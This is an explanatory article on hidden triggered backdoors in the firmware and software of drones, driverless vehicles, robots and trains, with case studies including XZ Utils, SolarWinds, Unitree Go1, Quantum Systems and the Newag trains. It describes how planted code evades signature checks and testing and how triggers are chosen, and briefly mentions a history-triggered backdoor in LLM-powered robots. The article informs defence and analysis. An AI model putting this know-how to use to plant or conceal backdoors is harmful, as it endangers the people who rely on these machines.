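# Hidden triggers in the firmware and software of autonomous systems

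## What a triggered backdoor is and why sealing a machine does not exclude it

Autonomous systems, which include drones, driverless vehicles and many robots, are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them without a person deciding each action. They all depend on software, including firmware, which is stored in a device's own chips and starts and runs its hardware. A triggered backdoor is a function that somebody has deliberately hidden in such a machine and that stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs. Security researchers call that condition the trigger and what the function then does the payload.

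One way to protect a machine from hackers is to seal it, so that it accepts no network connection, remote command or update once deployed. This blocks attacks from outside, but it does not affect code that was already in the machine, and such code may not need a message to start.

### From the sensor to the motor

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless vehicle. A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and measures distance by timing their reflections. A processor inside the sensor, running the sensor's firmware, turns thousands of reflections into a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of distances. The point cloud travels to the main computer, where an operating system and middleware (software that carries messages between programs) deliver it to the driving software. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues,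 2025) divides that software into stages. Perception, often a neural network, detects the pedestrian. Localization works out where the vehicle is, prediction estimates where the pedestrian will go, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering and braking commands. Motor controllers, small computers with their own firmware, carry out the commands.

Several companies helped produce that one signal. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026), a lidar's lasers, optics and chips come from a global supply chain, and third-party vendors often write its firmware. The firm that builds the sensor into a vehicle rarely inspects that code. The driving software may be open source, like Autoware, which runs on the widely used robotics middleware ROS, or Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu publishes. Waymo and Tesla write theirs in-house. Even then, the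 manufacturer's own code is only one of the six parts of the software supply chain that Haque and colleagues identify. The others are open-source libraries, commercial modules such as mapping services, the tools that build and test the software, the channels that distribute and update it, and the cloud services that support it in operation.

Drones combine parts and software from more varied sources. Commercial models commonly run one of two open-source flight programs, PX4 and ArduPilot, on off-the-shelf parts, according to *Drone Electronics Supply Chains Revealed*, a page from Altium, which sells electronics-design software. The British defence think tank RUSI (2025) describes Chinese-origin flight controllers (the boards that keep a drone stable and on course), motors and sensors as ubiquitous. US defence procurement law treats flight controllers, radios, cameras and operating software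 as critical components. *Rebuilding the Supply Chain*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that motors and navigation systems have since been added to the list, which now covers most of the path from sensor to motor. Figures on who makes the parts show who would have an opportunity to plant something, but they are not evidence that anyone has done so.

The location of the hidden code on this path matters. MITRE ATT&CK's *Modify Firmware* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, explains that malicious changes to firmware can give an attacker complete control of a device because firmware is among its lowest layers of programming. But an attacker may not need complete control of the vehicle. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that manufacturers harden and monitor steering and brakes far more than sensors, while the safety software accepts the sensors' output without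 checking it. Hidden code could therefore keep the vehicle from braking by deleting the pedestrian from the point cloud, without tampering with the brakes.

### The four parts of a backdoor

Journalists and researchers used the word "backdoor" loosely for years. In *Backdoors* (2018), Thomas and Francillon proposed defining it more strictly, as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by giving access to otherwise privileged functions or information. Such a backdoor has four parts and does not work if any of them is missing.

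The input source is where the deciding value comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock. The trigger is a yes-or-no test of that value. The payload is whatever the program does after a yes, and it ends in a privileged state, which is a system state that the person or program exploiting the backdoor should not have been able to reach. One example is a D-Link home router. Its input source was the network, and its trigger compared the name given by a visitor's browser with a fixed string. If they matched, the router skipped the password check and treated the visitor as a legitimate user.

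The fourth part must be adapted somewhat to fit a drone, because Thomas and Francillon wrote mainly about devices that people log in to, and nobody logs in to a sealed machine in flight. The equivalent is a state in which the hidden function controls something that only the legitimate software should control, such as a brake command or the contents of a point cloud.

All eleven real backdoors in Thomas and Francillon's table took their input from a network, although one, in a video recorder, also accepted it from an on-screen keyboard. Sealing would have blocked nearly all of them, which counts in its favour and should temper any claim that clock-driven or sensor-driven backdoors are common. However, the sample is biased. Thomas and Francillon note that most documented cases are simple, such as a fixed password in the code, and that examples of more complex backdoors are scarce. This may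 be because simple backdoors are easier for analysts to find.

The idea goes back to the early 1970s, when the usual name was "trap door". From March 1972 to June 1973, two US Air Force officers looked for vulnerabilities in Multics, an operating system that many users shared at once, and published their analysis in *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974). They found serious flaws, even though Multics was more secure than its contemporaries. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) rated those flaws as considerably less important than their demonstration that malicious software, in the form of trap doors and Trojan horses, could subvert the protection mechanism itself. Unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, whoever plants a trap door chooses where it goes and can take the likely inspection into account.

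### Bugs, features and off switches

A machine can do things its owner did not expect for reasons other than a backdoor. To sort the cases into categories, Thomas and Francillon model a system as a finite-state machine, a set of states and the conditions for moving between them. They compare four versions of it: the one the developer intended, the one that shipped, the one the user expects, and the one an analyst reconstructs by taking the software apart. The categories differ in which versions contain the suspicious function.

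| | Developer's version | Shipped version | User's expected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Impossible to tell | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | No | Yes | No |
| Disclosed privileged access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Developer" in this scheme means whoever put the function in. That may be a parts supplier, and the company whose name is on the product may know nothing about it.

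The first column is the hardest to judge. If the code contains a direct step from trigger to payload, such as a line that grants administrator rights to one particular username, Thomas and Francillon count it as intentional, since nobody writes such a line by accident. But an attacker can also plant a bug, such as a routine that mishandles overlong input, and exploit it later. No line of code then connects trigger to payload, and the planted bug is technically indistinguishable from an accidental one. Version records may help by showing when a change was made and under whose name, as they did after a failed attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel in 2003. Comparing successive releases can also help, as can finding a fragment of code that serves no purpose except to raise somebody's privileges. Thomas and Francillon concede that all this evidence rests on human judgment and is not proof. A direct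 step is also ambiguous, because somebody may have written it deliberately for debugging.

The Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, prompted such an argument. In March 2025 two researchers disclosed that it ran a remote-access service through which anyone with the right key could take complete control. AHA!, a security group with authority to assign official vulnerability numbers, classed the service as hidden functionality. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) states that the service started automatically whenever the robot was switched on and that the accompanying documentation did not mention it. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that the US congressman John Moolenaar called it intentional. Unitree replied that this was a vulnerability and that hackers had illegally obtained the key. Its statement, printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics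 Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, says that a backdoor differs from a vulnerability in "concealment and intent". The company argued that anyone could log in with the default password and see the files, and that the robot stayed offline unless its owner connected it.

Most of these statements are compatible. A program can start at every boot and still contact no one until the owner goes online. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a file counts as disclosed because a buyer could have found it. Judged by what users expect, Unitree's case on concealment looks weak, since few people browse a robot dog's file system. Its intent remains unclear. Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers, asked of Unitree's security record in general whether the flaws were there "on purpose, or is it sloppy development?" He thought both answers equally bad. Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid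 robots send data to China every 5 minutes* repeats his remarks.

A medical device produced a similar dispute in the same year. The US cybersecurity agency's fact sheet, CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, reported that the firmware of a patient monitor contained a fixed internet address and a hidden function that used it. Researchers at the security firm Claroty bought a monitor, removed its memory chip and read the same firmware. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concludes that it was most likely an insecure design. The operator manual printed the address and told hospitals to assign it to their own server, and the only way the researchers found to start an update was to press a button on the device. Much of the disagreement about intent therefore depended on the manual, which an analysis of the code alone would have missed. Claroty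 still considered the monitor unsafe, and had demonstrated an attack on it in 2022.

Openly agreed remote control belongs in the last row of the table. California's new rules for driverless vehicles let local emergency officials declare an area off limits, and manufacturers must then direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This is a powerful outside command, but everyone concerned knows it exists. An agreed off switch belongs in the same row. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in the question, makes a different distinction in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It accepts optional software features that the user controls, such as remote wiping of a lost phone, but rejects any off switch wired into a chip as a permanent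 flaw that attackers would exploit. That objection is about whether such a switch is wise, and a switch the owner knows about can be unwise without being a backdoor.

### What sealing removes

In Thomas and Francillon's terms, sealing a machine removes one input source but leaves several others. The machine still has a clock. It can usually determine its position, which reportedly played a part in the software locks that researchers found in Polish trains. It also keeps a record of its internal state, which can also act as a trigger. Bot Mutiny's *Michigan Technological University Researchers Demonstrate History-Based Backdoor Attacks on LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes an experimental backdoor that activates after a particular sequence of the robot's own past movements. Finally, an autonomous system needs sensors, and a neural network that interprets their data can contain a backdoor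 that responds to something in view.

Hallyburton and Pajic built a lidar backdoor that responds to a coded light signal. They compare that trigger with three others: a timer, the content of the scene, and a network message. Only the network message needs a connection. They object that a timer may go off during testing and gives the attacker no control over where the machine will be when it goes off. Recognizing a scene, they argue, takes computing power that sensor firmware can hardly spare. These objections support their own choice of design, and they are weaker outside a sensor. The main computer of a driverless car already interprets scenes, and testers won't detect a timer set for a date long after testing unless they move the clock forward.

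Sealing still makes the attacker's work harder. Without a connection, the attacker cannot send new instructions, correct a mistake or call off the attack. The attacker must choose the trigger and the payload in advance, and can only guess the conditions in which they will operate. Sealing also closes the update channel, which Hallyburton and Pajic list as one way malicious firmware can reach a sensor after delivery.

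Sealing a machine also takes the communication channel away from the defender. Haque and colleagues end their account of the life of vehicle software with monitoring and patching after deployment, and a sealed machine gets neither. If an engineer discovers a date trigger in a fleet of connected drones a month before the date, the operator can ground them the same day and send out a corrected program. If the drones are sealed, somebody has to reach each one physically, and a drone already on a long mission cannot be ordered home. A sealed robotaxi could not obey California's two-minute rule either, and its operator would lack the remote diagnostics that might reveal odd behaviour in one vehicle before the rest of the fleet followed.

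The relevant attacker, then, is someone who had access once, before deployment, and may have none afterwards. Hallyburton and Pajic call this a one-time foothold in the supply or maintenance chain. The attacker in their paper later brings a light source to within a few hundred feet of the vehicle, but an attacker whose trigger is a set time never has to return. In both cases, the attacker only has to do the work of corrupting a firmware image once, and the factory copies it into every unit of the production run, whereas an attack over a network or with a laser takes effort every time.

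## How hidden code gets in before deployment

An attacker with only one chance to plant code must choose where in the supply chain to do it. A build system, the computers and tools that turn source code into the program that ships, combines the company's own code with code from suppliers and open-source projects. The company then signs the resulting file with a cryptographic signature that shows who approved it and that it has not changed since. Finally, a server or a factory copies the file into the machines.

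A signature covers everything in the file when the company signs it. If hidden code is already there, it gets the company's genuine signature too, and every later check of that signature will succeed.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | What one success can reach | Checks that will not stop the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer or insider | Permission to change the product's code | Every unit of the product | Signature checks; often internal review |
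| Component supplier | Control of the supplier's code or network | Every product that contains the part, across brands | The supplier's signature; the buyer's acceptance tests |
| Open-source dependency | A maintainer's trust or account | Every program that includes the library | The project's signature; the manufacturer's signature |
| Build system | Access to the build computers | Every copy of each release they produce | Review of the source code; signature checks |
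| Signing key | The key and a way to deliver a file | Every device that trusts the key | Signature checks at installation and start-up |
| Update server | The ability to place a file there | Every customer who installs the update | All tests the manufacturer ran on the real release |
| Factory or shipment | Control of factory equipment, or the parcel | A production run, or a few units | Everything the software team did before production |

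### Insiders and suppliers

An employee who works on a machine's software can add hidden code using the access they already have. Many companies ask a second engineer to approve each change, but reviewers mostly look for accidental mistakes, and the employee knows what reviewers are likely to check.

In one insider case that reached court, Davis Lu, a developer at a company in Ohio, hid code in its network that checked whether his staff account was still active. When the company put him on leave in September 2019 and disabled the account, the code locked out thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted him in March 2025 and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August, according to the US Justice Department. Lu attacked office computers, not vehicles, but his code could check the trigger condition itself, so he did not have to send it a command.

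If the manufacturer itself wants the hidden function, internal review will not prevent it. The customer also cannot find the function by comparing the delivered version with the official one, because both contain it.

A component supplier can compromise more products than an employee of one manufacturer can, because several brands may buy the same part. Google described such a case in 2019. Some Android phone makers sent their phones' complete system software to an outside vendor to add features they could not build themselves, such as face unlock. Google believes that one vendor returned the software with a malicious program called Triada inside. The phone makers then installed it at the factory. The Russian security firm Dr.Web had already found a version of Triada on more than 40 cheap phone models.

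A carmaker is in a similar position to those phone makers, or a worse one, if it receives a lidar's firmware only as a finished program and judges it by how the sensor performs. A sensor can pass performance tests and still contain hidden code.

The supplier may also be a victim or an impostor. Since February 2026 the hacking group GhostShell has posed as a maker of interceptor drones to get into Ukrainian defence and procurement networks, according to 24 Kanal's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026), which cites the trade site Cyberpress. The campaign is not publicly known to have put hidden code in any drone, but it targets the people who decide whose products to trust.

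### An open-source library: XZ Utils

Manufacturers also build on open-source code that they neither write nor pay for. Developers download pretrained neural networks too, and an attacker can poison the data used to train them. To insert hidden code into an ordinary software library, an attacker needs the trust of the few people who can approve changes. The XZ Utils case is the best-documented example of someone earning that trust in order to abuse it.

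XZ Utils is a set of free data compression tools included in almost every version of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer in Finland, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began submitting small, useful improvements. The following spring, several accounts with almost no other presence online complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and his capacity was limited. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and soon published releases as well. Many researchers suspect that the accounts that complained belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan, but nobody has publicly established who was behind any of them.

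Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution, and hid it in files that looked like test data. A compression tool needs such files, including deliberately damaged ones, and people cannot read them the way they read source code. The test files were in the public repository where volunteers examine changes, but the instructions for unpacking the hidden program were only in the release package that Linux distributors download.

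The hidden code in XZ Utils targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to Linux computers remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ Utils, but some Linux distributors had modified OpenSSH to work with another part of the system, which loaded the XZ library. The trigger was a login attempt containing data signed with a secret key that only the attacker held, and the payload ran whatever commands came with it. OpenSSH behaved normally for everyone else, including anyone scanning the internet for vulnerable machines.

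The hidden code in the XZ library slowed logins slightly, which led to its discovery. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also develops the PostgreSQL database, was measuring performance on a test version of Debian Linux. He noticed that logins were using a surprising amount of processor time, even when they failed, and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund remembered odd error messages from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier, traced both clues to XZ, and published his findings on March 29.

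By then the backdoor had been in public releases for five weeks. It had entered test versions of Debian, Fedora and other systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, postponed the next test release of Ubuntu 24.04 by a week to rebuild its packages on fresh computers. Ubuntu 24.04 was the main platform for the 2024 edition of the robotics middleware ROS. If the backdoor had gone undetected for a few more months, it could plausibly have reached new robots as well as servers.

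The backdoor in XZ Utils passed every check that depends on trusting the maintainer, because Jia Tan signed the releases and had the authority to do so. A manufacturer that included the library in its own product would then have signed the code again.

The risk to a sealed machine is less clear. The XZ backdoor needed an incoming connection, so it would have stayed inactive in a drone that accepts none. But the same release could have carried a payload triggered by the date instead. That payload might also have been harder to notice, because Freund caught the extra work the code did on each login, and comparing a date takes a processor almost no time.

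### The build system: SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 SolarWinds distributed copies of Orion containing a backdoor that attackers had inserted without adding it to the company's stored source code.

SolarWinds later traced the first suspicious activity to January 2019. As a test, the attackers inserted harmless changes into its Orion software that autumn. The changes went out to customers in an October release, and nobody noticed. The attackers began inserting the real backdoor in February 2020.

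CrowdStrike, a security company that took part in the investigation, found that the attackers had installed a program on a build computer that waited for the compiler to start work on Orion. (A compiler translates source code into a program a computer can run.) The attackers' program checked that one source file was the expected version, swapped it for an altered copy, and put the original back after the build finished. Without the check, a mismatch could have made the build fail, which would have led engineers to investigate the machine. A programmer who inspected the stored source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, had described a more extreme possibility, in which the compiler itself inserts the backdoor.

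SolarWinds signed the altered program with its own valid certificate and, starting in March 2020, offered it to customers as a normal update. The attackers did not have to steal a signing key because the company's usual process applied the signature. In June, the attackers removed their tool from the build system.

The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. Many automated tests would miss it because they typically run a suspicious program for only minutes. After the delay, it checked for security software and for signs that it was running inside SolarWinds itself, and became inactive again if it found either. It contacted the attackers over the internet only after these checks.

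SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the affected versions. The White House counted nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies among the organizations the attackers went on to compromise. The attackers could spread the code widely and then choose their victims one by one because each infected computer sent data back to them. In an autonomous system with no outside connection, they would have had to write the selection criteria, such as location or serial number, into the code beforehand.

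In December 2020, the security firm FireEye was investigating a theft of its own hacking tools when it found that the intruders had entered through Orion. By then the backdoor had been in circulation for about nine months. In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Investigators could study the network traffic from the backdoor's outside connections, which a fleet of sealed machines would not produce.

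In the SolarWinds and XZ Utils attacks, the software customers received did not match the source code reviewers could read, so reviewers missed the hidden code. The XZ Utils attacker controlled the release itself, while the SolarWinds attacker controlled the computer that built SolarWinds' release. An independent rebuild from the stored source would have exposed the SolarWinds change. A rebuild would have exposed the XZ Utils change only if it started from the repository rather than the release package.

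### Stolen signing keys

An attacker who holds a company's signing key can skip the company's development process and write a file that its devices will accept as genuine. Two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, lost control of such keys, and the makers of Stuxnet signed parts of their malware with certificates from both. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. An attacker with a stolen key still needs a way to get the signed file onto the machine. The Iranian plant's control systems had no internet connection, and Stuxnet is usually thought to have reached them through infected USB drives.

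Firmware signing keys have also leaked. In 2023, criminals who had broken into the computer maker MSI published stolen data, in which the security firm Binarly found the firmware signing keys for 57 products. Anyone who downloaded the keys could sign firmware for those models.

A manufacturer can respond by declaring the key invalid and telling its devices to reject it. A sealed machine will not receive that message and will keep accepting files signed with the key, so a technician can install a malicious firmware image as easily as a legitimate one. Even a sound key shows only who approved a file, not whether the file is safe. This limit also matters when a machine checks its own software at start-up.

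### The update server: ASUS and Quantum Systems

A machine's manufacturer and owner may update it many times before it is sealed, and may keep updating the equipment around it afterwards. An attacker who controls the update server can substitute a different file after the manufacturer has tested the release.

In 2019 the security company Kaspersky reported that attackers had used the computer maker ASUS's own servers in 2018 to distribute a malicious version of the ASUS update program. The file had a valid ASUS signature. More than 57,000 of Kaspersky's customers had installed it, and Kaspersky estimated the total at over a million. But the main payload was meant for only about 600 machines, which the program identified by the hardware addresses of their network adapters. On all the others it did nothing further. An attacker can therefore distribute malicious code widely and still limit its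 main effect to a few chosen machines, by using information the code reads from each machine as the trigger.

The closest known case involving drones is more recent, and much less is public about it. In 2023, the German army's special forces chose the Vector, a reconnaissance drone made by the German company Quantum Systems, according to the company's *Spezialkräfte des Heeres der deutschen Bundeswehr nutzen zukünftig Vector Aufklärungsdrohnen* (2023). Ground crews use a program called Qbase to plan the Vector's missions, control its flights and process the information it collects.

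The company has confirmed that it detected an attack in late October 2026, which an internal investigation attributed to "hostile actors". It said it had contained the threat and that its aircraft were safe to use, according to B.T.'s *Tysk droneproducent udsat for cyberangreb fra fjendtlig aktør* (2026). In its November 12 announcement, the company did not say how the attackers got in or what their malware could do, Antipov (2026) notes in *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю*, an article on a Russian security news site. The next day, the company told Reuters that the German drones were flying again.

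The armed forces disclosed even less. B.T. reports that the defence ministry told the Financial Times it does not discuss the use or readiness of military equipment for security reasons, and that the military had no immediate comment. Accounts of the grounding rest on the press and on the company's remark to Reuters. They are still good evidence that it happened, because the company had strong commercial reasons to deny it. German authorities have also confirmed that prosecutors in Bamberg are investigating persons unknown, according to a spokesman in dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026).

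Reports of a supply-chain attack involving the German drone maker Quantum Systems come from Der Spiegel and the Financial Times. Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı* cites Der Spiegel's report, based on security sources, that intruders had entered the company's network and planted malware in an update for Qbase. A source told the Financial Times that customers had received a warning about an infected file from the Qbase update server. Карымова's *FT* (2026), on the Russian state news site Vesti, relays this and describes the military's pause as precautionary. Kommersant's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026), summarizing both reports, says the fake update had already reached servers belonging to the armed forces and other customers when a check there exposed it.

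No public evidence shows that this malware was conditional. It may have waited for a particular mission or date, or it may have been ordinary spying software that started at once. The technical details that would settle the question were still unpublished when Antipov wrote on November 15. Without them, outsiders also cannot tell whether the file carried a valid signature, which would help show whether the attackers had reached the company's signing process or only its server. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Germany's domestic intelligence service had warned earlier that defence companies supporting Ukraine faced a heightened risk of Russian attack, but that warning does not identify who attacked this company.

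There is no public confirmation that the malware reached the aircraft. Antipov reports that it is unknown how many customers installed the file or whether the attackers gained lasting access to their systems. Qbase runs on the ground, so infecting it is not the same as changing a flight controller's firmware.

A drone that accepts no communication in flight still needs a mission before take-off, which it gets from the ground software. In principle, somebody who controls the planning program could alter a route or a no-fly boundary without touching the aircraft's own code, and a check of the aircraft's firmware would not reveal the change. There are no reports that this happened to the Vector, but anyone who wants to protect a drone from tampering also has to consider the laptop used to prepare it.

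Euronews' *Bundeswehr besorgt nach Cyberangriff auf deutsche Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026) reported that the German military stopped flying all the company's drones. The military evidently could not quickly rule out a danger to its aircraft. Antipov, citing the Financial Times, reports that the restrictions kept the manufacturer out of a recent military exercise. An attacker may therefore be able to ground drones without a working payload, if the operator suspects there is one.

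### The factory and the shipment

An attacker can alter even a clean, signed file at the factory, where a programming station writes it into each unit's chips. The altered units will still pass a final test that only checks whether they work. A device that verifies signatures when it starts may reject the altered file. But the factory often installs the verification key too, and an attacker who controls the station could replace both the file and the key.

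An attacker who intercepts equipment during shipment, after the manufacturer's final checks, reaches far fewer machines but can choose which ones. A 2010 US National Security Agency document, published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers abroad, installing a hidden means of access and sending it on.

Israel's intelligence services created their own supply chain, using front companies to sell the Lebanese group Hezbollah thousands of pagers with explosives inside. They set off the explosives with a message in September 2024. The operation is strong evidence that a state will spend years on a product meant for one customer. It is only a partial parallel to code hidden in a sealed machine, because the pagers contained a physical charge and were triggered over a network.

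Other claims of factory tampering remain unproven. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made for the US company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. To check a shipment of drones for tampering, a buyer would have to open some of them, read out the firmware and compare it with a copy obtained by another route. This can expose a change made in the factory or in transit, but not one that was already in the firmware when the manufacturer signed it.

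## What can serve as a trigger

Besides getting code into a signed firmware image, the attacker has to choose a condition that will be true when the payload is supposed to run and false while engineers are testing the machine. If the machine is sealed, it has to be able to observe that condition itself.

### What a machine can observe

Time is the easiest condition for a program to check. The program can compare the clock with a fixed date, or it can count hours of operation, which works even if the machine does not know the date. Some flight controllers in small drones have no clock that keeps running when the power is off, and they get the date from navigation satellites. Jamming the satellite signal could stop a date trigger from firing in these drones, but an hour counter would keep working.

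To use location as a trigger, hidden code only has to compare the machine's position with a stored area, such as an airfield or a repair yard. Most autonomous machines get their position from satellites, though a driverless car can work it out from a stored map and its lidar.

A machine's identity consists of its serial numbers, its hardware addresses and the parts attached to it. These rarely change, so a check on identity selects which machines to affect, and some other condition sets the timing. The attackers who corrupted the ASUS update program used an identity check this way. Internal state, such as distance travelled, battery charge and time spent standing still, changes with use.

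A trigger can also be a specific sequence of inputs, such as button presses on a control panel or, in one experiment, a robot's own recent movements. Finally, a trigger can be a signal sent to the machine over a network or through its sensors, like the coded light in Hallyburton and Pajic's lidar experiment.

| What the code checks | Works on a sealed machine? | Who controls the moment? | Likely to fire in testing? | Likely to fire by accident? |
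|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes, with a working clock | The attacker, in advance | No, unless testers move the clock past the date | Not before the date; afterwards it fires in every unit, wanted or not |
| Elapsed time | Yes | The attacker sets the delay; the owner's use of the machine does the rest | Only if the test outlasts the delay | Yes, if the owner uses the machine more or less than expected |
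| Location | Yes, if it can determine its position | The owner, by sending it there | No, unless the test site is inside the area | Depends on the size of the area and who else goes there |
| Identity | Yes | Nobody; it selects machines | Only on a matching unit | Very unlikely with a unique number |
| Internal state | Yes | The owner, through ordinary use | Yes, if the state is common | Yes, if the state is common |
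| Sequence of inputs | Yes, through controls or sensors | Whoever produces the inputs | Unlikely if it is long or odd | Unlikely if it is long or odd |
| Network message | No | The attacker, at the time | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Signal to a sensor | Yes | Anyone within range who knows the signal | Very unlikely if it is coded | Unlikely, unless it resembles something ordinary |
| Combination | Yes, if every part does | Depends on the parts | Less likely than any one part | Less likely than any one part |

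Too few cases are known to measure these chances, so the ratings are judgments. Combining conditions makes an accidental match less likely, but it also raises the odds that the trigger never fires.

### The Newag trains

Passenger trains in Poland are the best-documented case of such conditions in a vehicle. The trains have drivers and are not autonomous, but their onboard computers can keep them from moving. The researchers who examined the trains said in a statement carried by Railway Technology that the software could not be updated remotely. The reported conditions also did not depend on a message from outside.

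The Polish manufacturer Newag builds the Impuls, an electric train used by several operators in Poland. One of them, Koleje Dolnośląskie, hired an independent company, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), to do maintenance work. In 2022 the trains began to fail while in SPS's care. RailTarget reports that SPS already had two disabled trains in its workshop when it brought in a working one to tow one of them away, and that the working train also stopped once it was coupled to the disabled one. Another Impuls stopped in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of its trains out of service, Koleje Dolnośląskie had to change its timetable and find replacements.

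According to Notes from Poland, SPS could find no sign of an error. Its contractual penalties eventually reached 2 million złoty (€462,000). Koleje Dolnośląskie concluded that SPS lacked the know-how to service modern trains and sent the trains back to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found them working. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains. RailTarget reports that the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention such a system.

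SPS then hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish team known for competing in hacking contests. According to *Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024), the trains' controllers keep their program in one kind of memory and their settings in another, and both survive a loss of power. The researchers copied the software from working and stopped trains, converted it to a form people can read, and looked for differences. In one model, the 45WE, a stored value had stopped the trains, and they started again once the researchers changed it.

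The programs could stop a train under several conditions. One was standing still for more than 21 days. Another was being in certain areas, which turned out to cover independent workshops. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* gives the condition as ten days at such a location. Krechetov and Savenkova (2024), in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, also mention a lock after a million kilometres.

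A train that stands still for three weeks is often in a workshop, so an idle timer would trigger on many of the trains that a rival was servicing. It would also trigger on trains that their operators had parked for other reasons. Adding the workshops' coordinates as a second condition would prevent most of those accidental triggers, but it would leave much stronger evidence of purpose, because it is hard to think of a safety reason for listing competitors' coordinates, whereas somebody could defend an idle timer alone as a clumsy safety feature.

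An unusual condition, found only in train 31WE-015, locked the train every year on November 21, unlocked it on December 1, locked it again on December 21 and unlocked it on January 1. Woźniak notes that an independent yard had been due to service the train in November 2021. A programming mistake would explain the dates. If a program checks separately whether the day is at least 21 and whether the month is at least 11, both are true only in late November and late December. Whoever wrote the condition may have wanted a permanent lock from November 21, 2021. If so, the mistake made the trigger fire in later years when no rival was servicing the train, which helped to expose it.

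#### How people unlocked the trains

Dragon Sector released most of the trains by changing stored values without modifying the program. A modified program would have needed a full new certification before the trains could legally return to public tracks. No stored value would release the calendar-based lock on 31WE-015, so the researchers left that train as it was. The owner of a sealed machine could similarly find a trigger but lack the right or the signing key to remove it. The practical remedy may be to keep the machine parked on certain days.

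Newag's technicians could also unlock the trains. In *We've not been trained for this*, the abstract of a talk given with two fellow researchers, q3k writes that operators revealed they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock one train, a job that took ten minutes. When Woźniak asked how the technicians did it, a Newag spokesman said only that they had restored the "integrity" of the systems. Dragon Sector also reported finding an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that released the lock. If so, somebody had built a second hidden trigger to undo the first. A later version of the software no longer accepted the sequence.

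#### Newag's denial

Newag (2023) called the accusation slander. Its president, Zbigniew Konieczek, said the service company had failed to do its job and had invented a conspiracy theory to escape the penalties. Newag added that servicing trains it had already delivered brought in only about 5 percent of its revenue, whereas servicing was SPS's main business. That weakens the motive but does not remove it. In its white paper *Biała księga chronologia* (2025), Newag wrote that it could not take responsibility for anomalies caused by unauthorized interference with the control system. It also accused the researchers of endangering passengers.

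The trains stopped before SPS hired Dragon Sector, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that outsiders had added the locks. Newag then conceded in its lawsuit that the researchers had not installed any modified software. A manager at another operator, Koleje Mazowieckie, told a parliamentary meeting that the company ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen the problem only in these trains.

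The screens in the driver's cab, which run on separate software from the controllers, apparently showed a copyright warning if a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days. Woźniak also argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if an intruder had tampered with the controllers and chosen the same number. Newag's spokesman said he did not know what caused the warning, "as we are not the authors."

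That answer does not rule out a supplier. Grabiec (2024), then head of the Polish prime minister's office, listed Newag and the maker of the trains' control software as separate companies that the competition authority had questioned. The code in a finished train may not show which company wrote a given function.

#### The investigations and the lawsuit

According to Poland's infrastructure ministry (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025), the national computer security team, CSIRT NASK, judged Dragon Sector's technical reports credible and consistent with accepted methods. This judgment covers the analysis but does not establish who wrote the code.

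In February 2024, the acting national prosecutor, Bilewicz (2024), said prosecutors in Kraków were investigating whether somebody had misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss. The suspected offences include fraud and computer fraud. A year later, Myrcha (2025), a state secretary at the justice ministry, wrote that one of the investigation's main aims was to identify the people who introduced the mechanisms. The prosecutors planned to ask a scientific institution to establish how the trains were built and how the software entered use. At that stage, the evidence did not support treating the case as one of endangering the public. The investigation was still open in May 2025, according to Ministerstwo Infrastruktury.

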